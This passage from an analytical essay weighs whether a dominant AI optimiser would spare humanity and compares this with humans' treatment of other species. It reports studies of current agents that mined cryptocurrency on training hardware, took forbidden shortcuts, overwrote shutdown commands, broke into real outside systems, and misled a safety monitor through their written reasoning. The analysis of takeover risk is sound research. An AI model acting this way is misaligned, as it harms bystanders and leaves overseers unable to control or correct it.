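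Shelters would be harder to provide if the optimiser had begun to take Earth apart. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that air, food and a protected environment would then be complex, expensive products. An AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival would not pay for a place in a space habitat. People would have a better chance if the optimiser decided to spare them while Earth still provided air, food and protection naturally.

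### Guarding people

An optimiser that kept people alive might also have to make sure they never threatened it. Shulman suggested giving each person several superintelligent guards. Ten guards for each of eight billion people, each using 100 watts, about as much as a human body, would need 8 trillion watts in total. That is less than half of humanity's present energy use and about two parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output. Nobody knows how much power such a guard would need, but even a thousand times this total would be a tiny share of the Sun's output.

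Any remaining danger from people could matter more to the optimiser than the energy. If sparing them raised its chance of losing everything by one in a billion, that would be as bad for it as a five-year delay. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He is more worried about weak AIs, which might find it hard to remove the threat from people without killing them. Such an AI might also find it useful to ruin the power stations and farms that people depend on.

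### Impatience

An agent with a discount rate of 10% a year would value everything that followed a month's delay about 0.8% less than it would without the delay, because 1 / 1.1^(1/12) is about 0.992.

| Discount rate per year | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
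| 1% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 126 | 1 in 11 |

If the optimiser discounts the future at even a very low rate, a delay loses it far more value through discounting than through lost galaxies. For a month's delay to reduce the value of its future by less than a billionth, the rate would have to be below about one part in 80 million a year. At that rate, a benefit nearly 60 million years away would still be worth half as much to the optimiser as the same benefit now. Slight care is therefore enough only if the optimiser is extraordinarily patient by human standards, or if its care is much greater than a billionth.

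Impatience also makes Earth a larger part of what the agent stands to gain. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a benefit a thousand years away is worth less than one part in 10⁴¹ of the same benefit now, so galaxies millions of light-years away are worth almost nothing to the agent. It would care mainly about what it could do in the next few decades, when Earth might supply much of its industry. Comparing Earth with Ord's 20 billion galaxies would therefore understate how much Earth matters to the agent.

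Programmers often train AI systems to prefer earlier rewards, partly because this makes learning easier. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had never seen code without a strong time discount. But a system trained this way won't necessarily apply the same discount to the future of the universe.

Greenblatt thinks that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would have less to gain from a long struggle and more reason to accept a deal with people. Impatience should then be less common among AIs that seize power than among AIs in general. This reasoning is much less reassuring if people hand over control gradually, since the AI then needs no long struggle.

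### Rivals and neglected priorities

An arms race can make even a perfectly patient optimiser lose more by protecting Earth. In the earlier example of two equal rivals that double in size every month, the one that gives up a month to protect Earth ends with a third of everything instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, about 20 billion times the proportion a patient optimiser without rivals would lose from the same delay.

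Greenblatt notes that rapid expansion would happen even if only some AIs wanted it, unless those that preferred to wait reached an agreement with them or fought them.

Slight care can also fail because nobody acts on it. People and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, because even a small task takes time to notice, plan and carry out. Someone who gave a cause a billionth of their time would spend about 0.03 seconds a year on it. Greenblatt thinks AIs could plausibly neglect human survival in this way but probably wouldn't, and that AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at small tasks than people are.

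An optimiser that had captured the Sun's output could easily spare the energy to consider what to do with Earth, since a billionth of that output is about 20,000 times humanity's present energy use. But it would have to decide before its factories ruined the planet, when it was much smaller and perhaps still fighting for control.

### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky had often heard people who want AI to advance as fast as possible claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large, and he wrote his essay to rebut this. He compares the claim to expecting money from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault had $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is about $77. He won't send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. He could spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but, Yudkowsky writes, "'if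 he wanted to' is doing almost all of the work". If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy 2.2 billion of them, and any particular thing would probably still not be among them.

Some readers thought the example supported the other side. By one reader's estimate, Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for people in need would have been right. Christiano pointed out that societies would also willingly spend larger shares than this on many minor goals. According to another commenter, an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates and answered this objection by saying that Gates does give money away, but for his own purposes, and still won't give it to you.

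Another reply was that Arnault has to refuse strangers because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would take more than $600 billion, whereas humanity is asking for only one Earth, and already has it. A critic answered that humans would not be the only ones asking, and imagined a far more advanced AI with a long line of earlier AI models behind it, each with at least as good a claim to a planet as humanity's, as well as poorer AIs that it would rather help. A defender of the hopeful view replied that humans already exist, so an AI can't avoid choosing what happens to them, and that this choice hardly conflicts with its plans for the rest of the universe.

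Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that keeping humanity alive would take few of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky writes that if someone could make an AI want to preserve humanity, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large, since a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be enough to keep everyone alive. His argument covers only superintelligences that don't care about people, and several readers complained that the title implied a broader claim. He and Christiano disagree about whether an AI would have any preference for keeping people alive, and whether that preference would be one people could live with.

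Yudkowsky is right that even a small sacrifice needs a motive. If w, the weight on human survival, is exactly zero, the optimiser has no reason to give up even a trillionth of what it could otherwise gain. But when the sacrifice is small, a much weaker motive is enough. With w at one in a million, a patient optimiser without rivals would accept a year's delay even if the resulting loss were 5,000 times as large. But if it discounted the future at 10% a year, the same weight would not justify even an hour's delay.

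## What present AI systems show about resources and bystanders

Researchers can observe what present AI agents do when using someone else's money, or leaving someone else worse off, would help with a task, although nobody can measure how much weight a future optimiser would put on human survival. These agents are language models that can run programs, edit files and use websites. They have learned from human writing, work under supervision, and are weak compared with a dominant optimiser. Their behaviour is better evidence of the motives that current training produces than of what a machine would do once nobody could stop it.

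### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of a model called ROME, reports that during training the model opened a connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for this, and the tasks did not require it. The developers learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, and their times matched episodes in which ROME was running code.

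The developers were using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. They call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of this training, which sounds like Omohundro's prediction that agents will gather resources for almost any goal. But cryptocurrency doesn't seem useful for ROME's programming tasks. ROME may have reproduced something from its training text, since plenty of published code mines coins on other people's servers. The incident is good evidence that an agent can take resources nobody offered it, but it does little to show that ROME had a use for them.

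### Shortcuts when the approved route fails

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how often, and when, AI agents take unapproved shortcuts. They gave ten models seven computing tasks of the sort an office might delegate, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud computing credits. The agent could cut the team's usage and request more credits, or it could take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to use an account with a larger allowance or to disable a scheduled shutdown.

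Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and a threat to survival | 3 |
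| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

The agents took the shortcut most often when they could not finish the task without it, and almost never when it was useless. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Telling them the task was critical made no difference.

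Models also differed greatly. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. In one run with the approved route blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, took them from another team, and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4.

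Whether Earth stays habitable for humans depends partly on how much an agent takes, as well as whether it takes anything. GLM-5.1 took what it needed to cover the shortfall and had no use for more than 500 credits. All seven tasks could be finished, whereas Soares's argument is about goals that can't be. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents will sometimes take what a task needs even when instructed not to, but it can't show how much they would take for a task they could never finish.

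Earlier experiments produced more dramatic behaviour that is harder to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the attempt to teach apes language, describes agents playing chess against a powerful program. They occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told in a prompt that they could not win by normal play. In another experiment, models working on maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut themselves down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that traced much of this resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. If so, the models may have been trying to finish their work as they understood it rather than to survive.

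### Whether an agent will pay to spare an animal

An agent can also harm others without taking anything for itself. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that agents using 11 leading models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs across 201 office tasks. The rate was still 12.8% in runs where the agent did what the user had asked. The tests included deliberate traps, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. The results still illustrate Russell's point that a system can satisfy its objective while damaging things the objective leaves out.

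Christiano's argument for slight care is about what an AI would give up to avoid such damage. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly, though with animals in a simple game. Language models drove tractors across a farm to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 extra units. In the paper's example, a full tank held 208 units, and the tractors always had enough fuel to harvest all the corn without hitting anything.

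One version of the instructions said that the team's score would depend partly on its morality, without defining the word. The other mentioned only the harvest and teamwork. Both told the models to act as though the consequences were real.

| Model | Animals driven over when morality counted | When the instructions left morality out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
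| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

These models all reason before they answer. Two simpler models that don't drove over nearly every animal in both versions.

The models could take harm to animals into account. When the instructions mentioned morality, Haiku's reasoning described a pig as a living creature and concluded that avoiding harm to it was worth 2 units of fuel, but without that instruction Haiku described the pig as an obstacle. Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, so the models may have spared some animals because they were property. They also took corn from a neighbour's field, which the game listed as a possible destination, and the instruction about morality did not reduce this.

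A detour used about 1% of a tank that never ran dry. That share is ten million times the billionth of its resources that Christiano's slightly caring AI would give up. At face value, then, most of these models put almost no weight on the animals unless the instructions brought up morality. But the models often described the task as a game or a simulation in their reasoning, and people run over animals in video games without being cruel to real ones. The instability of the models' behaviour is more troubling. Adding four lines about how to operate the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18%. If a dominant optimiser's concern for others depended this much on its instructions, people would need to control those instructions, which they could not do after displacement.

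### Harm to outsiders whom a model took for simulated

Some present systems have harmed real outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises in which the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to it.

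Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, hid what they did, or worked together. But it judged their behaviour reckless because they kept trying to complete the task even when this could hurt others. It also found that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful code that 15 outside systems then installed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this after only about 1% of its actions. It also briefly tried to get money for something its plan required, then found a free alternative. Like GLM-5.1, it looked for resources to complete a task rather than to accumulate them.

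Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. Stronger hints that the outside systems were real made Mythos 5 mention this more often but barely changed what it did. When a message said plainly that the target was real, the model always abandoned its original plan, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A model that gave outsiders no weight would have had little reason to stop. But Mythos 5 may have stopped because it believed the rules of the exercise put real systems off limits, not because it cared about their owners. A reminder of those rules stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier. Obeying such rules would not protect anyone after displacement, because people would no longer be giving the orders.

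Matolcsi hoped that an AI unsure whether its world was real would spare people in case somebody was testing it. In these exercises, the models instead treated that doubt as permission. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had decided that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so the percentages may overstate how often the models would cause such harm in the real world. Matolcsi's plan also depends on a reward for sparing people, which these exercises did not offer.

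The incidents also show how a developer's choices affect a model's restraint. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left them out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and partly because employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such tasks was less inclined to explain away inconvenient evidence.

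### What one developer says it wants

Anthropic wants its general-access models to consider bystanders. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should weigh harms to third parties, non-human beings and the wider world. They compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports that the document also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

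An optimiser with these values would give human survival far more weight than slight care requires. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it has some influence on how Claude behaves. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that the models may not live up to the document. They therefore ask Claude to put human oversight ahead of even its own ethical judgment for now, in case training has left it with harmful values that people need to correct.

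In earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since substantially reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail tests, according to a 2026 post on its alignment research blog. However, good results in a familiar test are weaker evidence than good results in a new one, and Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how Mythos 5 would behave in the security exercises.

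### Many agents sharing one resource

Critch and Christiano worry about what competing machines would do to one another's surroundings. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a much milder version of this competition, in which agents worked for different people who needed the same limited resource. They compared a single agent that served everyone with groups of separate agents that could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four simulated settings.

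| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Machines that test code before a software release | Value of the released work, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

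In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Across the models tested, a single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Greed explains only part of these results. In the computing tests, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Much of the loss came from agents that did nothing. As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. In the food and travel tests, agents often placed the order before reading the message containing the request.

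So a group of agents can use a shared resource poorly without any of them intending to, as the theory of competing machine firms predicts. But these agents were not growing, replacing one another or fighting for survival, so the tests can't show whether competition would favour ruthless ones. Nearly everyone affected also had an agent acting for them, whereas the people in Critch's story end up with none.

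The problem was also fairly easy to fix. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the computing groups and told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. AI systems with the goal of protecting a shared atmosphere could presumably appoint a leader or adopt rules too, but in these tests the researchers decided what the rules should achieve.

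### Supervision and power

Present agents may behave better when they think they are being watched. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 that its shift on the farm was an evaluation, without mentioning the animals, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19% to 10%. Haiku's behaviour hardly changed, and monitoring did not reduce shortcuts in the office tasks. The evidence is mixed, but some good behaviour may depend on having an observer, and a dominant optimiser would not have one.

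Supervision can also fail while people are still in charge. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

The agents' lack of power limits the evidence even more. None of them could have diverted a river or covered a continent with solar panels, so their restraint towards the habitat is untested. Tarsney found that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents close to absolute power, so a weak agent's good behaviour is least informative about a dominant optimiser. The bad behaviour is also an uncertain guide, because Anthropic's models were doing exercises in which they were told to break into something.

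More capable models have not consistently behaved worse. The animals' death rates did not track the models' capability, and the newer Claude models did less harm than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation. This mildly supports Christiano's view that training can leave an AI with some concern for others. But Anthropic discovered how reckless Mythos 5 could be only after the model had acted on real systems. Anthropic then changed how it trains and tests later models, a correction nobody could make after a machine had taken control.

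## What humans have done to other species

Humans have had charge of other species' habitats, but no AI system has yet. The human record is the only evidence of what happens to other species when one becomes far better at planning, and it is cited both by people who expect machines to ruin Earth and by people who expect them to spare it.

### Biomass, extinctions and protected land

According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), the world's mammals weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Humans make up 36% of this, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all the wild mammals on land. Bar-On and colleagues estimated almost the same shares in 2018, as summarised in Global Agriculture's *Humans have destroyed 83% of wild mammals, biomass census shows*. The wild figure is rough because researchers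 have population estimates for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and model the rest.

The total weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years. Meanwhile, people have used fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops to raise the total weight of all land mammals about ninefold. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the media and campaigners have largely ignored how uncertain the prehistoric figures are.

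*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen by more than half since the 1850s, from about 200 million tonnes. Marine mammals lost about 70% of their biomass, although only about 2% of their species died out. Counting extinct species can therefore miss most of the damage. If an optimiser reduced the human population by the same 70%, humanity would survive, but with about 2.5 billion people instead of more than eight billion.

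Documented extinctions are fairly rare. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found that 989 (0.6%) of the about 163,000 species assessed by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) are extinct, though the IUCN has assessed few insects and other small animals. They also found that people have wiped out 102 genera (groups of closely related species) since 1500, and that these losses peaked more than a century ago.

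About three-quarters of those genera lived only on islands, where invasive species, such as rats that arrived on ships, are the main cause of extinction. Most of the others lived in fresh water. The slowdown may not last, since *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports that 34% of land vertebrates found only on islands are threatened, compared with 19% of other land vertebrates.

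People also take much of the plant growth that other animals would eat. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) compares what grows now with what would grow if nobody used the land. People appropriate 19% of that potential growth through harvesting, building and clearing. The share is 68% on cropland and 15% on grazing land.

Governments have also set land aside. According to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, protected areas covered 17.4% of the world's land by August 2026, or about 18.5% with other conserved areas included. The figure for the ocean was about 10%. Governments have promised to conserve 30% of both by 2030, but the IUCN cautions that greater coverage is not enough without good management.

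### The American horse

Soares used the horse to show what happens to a species that is no longer useful. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives the U.S. figures.

| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

Cars and tractors caused the fall. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites one study of Southern farms in 1943, in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating expenses of some jobs by up to half. Work animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms, whose owners often could not afford a tractor. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them on fewer than ten days a year.

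Few owners kept feeding horses they didn't need, although nobody had set out to get rid of horses. Between 1948 and 1958, slaughterhouses turned about 40% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

The population then recovered to 6.65 million, a quarter of the 1915 peak, according to the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study*. Racing, competition and recreation each generate nearly six times as much economic activity as traditional work. The council is a lobbying group and benefits from high estimates, but there is little doubt that most American horses are now kept for pleasure or sport.

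Affection has protected horses less steadily than the recovery suggests. The same council counted 9.2 million horses in 2003. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) reports that new foal registrations across 11 breeds fell by 55% between 2001 and 2022, and attributes part of the fall to the recession that began in 2007.

Wild horses survive for a different reason, which is that a 1971 law put them under federal protection. Until the 1960s, anyone could catch them to sell as pet food, or kill them to leave more grass for livestock. The Bureau of Land Management's *Program Data* lists an estimated 85,466 wild horses and burros on public land in March 2026, more than three times the agency's maximum of 25,592 for that land. The agency keeps another 58,000 in corrals and pastures, at a cost of $101 million in 2024. In 2004 Congress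 told the agency to sell some of the animals without restrictions, but the agency's policy is still not to sell any for slaughter.

The United States spent $153 million on the whole programme in 2024, about five millionths of its economic output, even though the animals compete with Americans' cattle. Christiano guessed that an AI would give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by sparing humanity. The programme's share of US output is at least 5,000 times as large.

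### Why other species are still here

Horses have survived because people find them useful, are fond of them and protect them by law. Many other species survive because people have no use for the places where they live, or because getting rid of them would be too difficult.

| Reason for survival | Example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Cattle, which make up 38% of all mammal biomass | A cheaper substitute |
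| Affection | Dogs and riding horses | A change in tastes or incomes |
| Law | Wild horses on public land | Repeal, or a lack of enforcement |
| Neglect | Animals in remote deserts | A new use for the land |
| Cost of removal | Rats and malarial mosquitoes | Better technology |

Human neglect and the difficulty of removing a species probably protect the most species, since people farm, admire or pass laws to protect relatively few, and hardly any beetles. These protections would also be the least reliable under a dominant optimiser, because a growing machine industry would find uses for land that people ignore, and a more capable machine could remove people more easily than people can remove rats.

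A species that is useful to humans may survive only in a greatly altered form. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in the seventeenth century, but cattle now have a greater total weight than any other mammal species. How most cattle live and when they die depends on what suits their owners.

### By-product or preservation

On the pessimistic reading, humans have harmed other species largely through indifference. Few of the people who ploughed grassland or dammed rivers had anything against the animals there. They wanted food and power, and destroyed the animals' habitat as a by-product. An optimiser pursuing unrelated goals could do the same to people.

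The case for optimism is that people began protecting nature once they could afford to. They now protect more than a sixth of the world's land, including habitat for many species they don't need. If humans set aside that much land while many of them are still poor, a machine with the resources of a whole solar system might set aside one planet.

Both readings fit the evidence, because people have been indifferent to some species and generous to others. But the order of events favours the pessimistic reading, since most large-scale conservation came after the damage and has usually preserved what was left.

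In the argument over Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight, a critic of the hopeful view said that humans had set aside only occasional low-value fragments of land as national parks, mostly for their own pleasure, and had never reserved Africa for wild primates. Another reader answered that Earth's share of the planets' mass is probably no larger than parks' share of Earth's land. Earth's share is 0.22%, which is much smaller than the share of land in protected areas of all kinds.

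A third reader objected that the comparison should weigh land by its economic value. Figures from Matej and colleagues partly support this. Wilderness covers about 36% of the land they studied but has only 24% of its potential plant growth, so people have tended to leave the less fertile land alone. Others replied that parks look unproductive partly because nobody may build in them, and that some are near large American cities, where the land would be valuable.

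At first, Earth would be the best site in the Solar System for an optimiser, because the factories, mines and power stations would already be here. Sparing it then would be like giving up the best farmland to wild animals, which people have seldom done. Once industry had spread through space, sparing Earth would be a much smaller sacrifice, more like creating a park in a desert.

The critic also suggested that a machine interested in humans could learn more from simulations, which would use far fewer resources than a planet. Parks exist because enough people wanted real forests and animals. An optimiser would need a similar preference for real humans over simulated ones.

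### Is the wish to conserve a human accident?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superhuman AI would want to preserve nature. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of their online supplement, they call the human wish to do so a "weird contingent drive", meaning that it arose from the particular history of one species. They expect an AI to develop strange desires of its own instead.

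They add that people's concern for other species is uneven. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public attention. People's other values also affect what they want to preserve. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. With good enough technology, many people would rather alter the fly than preserve it unchanged. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent, and breed people who felt no loneliness and had no interest in music.

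The history of cattle supports the worry about alteration, though people without music would still need a habitable planet.

The wish to preserve other species may not be rare in machines, even though it arose in humans by accident. Developers train language models on a great deal of human writing, including plenty about endangered species, so a model could pick up the wish without sharing the history that produced it. A machine might also care about humans the way people care about pandas rather than the way they care about earwigs. One reader of the essay on sunlight pointed out that humans have a special place in any AI's history because they built the first ones, though this would matter only to a machine that cared about its origins.

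### A scenario in which 99% of the world is a preserve

A 2026 debate shows that conservation can leave much unsettled even when people want it. *AI 2040*, a scenario, describes a world in which nature reserves and historic places cover 99% of the land by 2036. Robot industry is limited to a few special zones and is moving mostly into space. Many people live in tall, self-contained developments, and people still have property rights and zoning laws.

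*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a forum post about the scenario, asks who would pay for this and who would decide. If people just moved away, buildings would rot and the land would run wild, and perhaps nobody would value the result. If governments planned it, they would have to deal with everyone who wanted to stay. A market might preserve the richest neighbourhoods first. Footpaths, buildings and wildlife all need upkeep, and much of the knowledge needed for it exists only in local communities.

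One reply was that farming uses most of the land people occupy, and could move indoors if electricity and labour became cheap. Its author expected early superintelligent AI to need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably far less. That may be true at first, but solar farms on 1% of Earth's surface would supply only about two and a half times humanity's present energy use, so a solar-powered industry on the ground would outgrow them after little more than one doubling of today's energy use.

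Keeping Earth habitable would be easier than keeping Paris as it looked in 2025, because the air and oceans need no upkeep if industry stays small or moves away. People in the scenario can insist that industry does so, but after humans are displaced, it would depend on the machines' goals.

### How far the comparison holds

Humans breathe the same air as other mammals, drink the same fresh water and eat plants that need a similar climate. When people clean up a river or limit pollution for their own sake, other species benefit. A machine that needed none of these things would have no such reason to protect them, so the human record probably understates the danger of domination by machines.

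The limits of human ability have also protected other species. After thousands of years of farming, people still take less than a fifth of the land's potential plant growth. Even so, wild mammals have lost most of their biomass. Machines that doubled their industry every year or two could take a much larger share of that growth in far less time.

Humans may fare better than other species have, because developers can try to make an AI care about people before it becomes powerful. Other species had no such influence over human values, and they can't explain what they need as people can. But an AI that learns human values could also learn those that led to the biomass figures. It might become a conservationist if it learned from what people write about animals, but if it learned from what people do to animals, it might treat humans as livestock or as an obstacle.

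The speed of change also matters. People hunted many of the large whales close to extinction, but they had time to change their minds while some were still alive. Greenspoon and colleagues found that marine mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades. An optimiser whose industry doubled every year could turn a safe climate into a lethal one in about a year, so any concern it had for humans would need to affect its plans before the damage became obvious.
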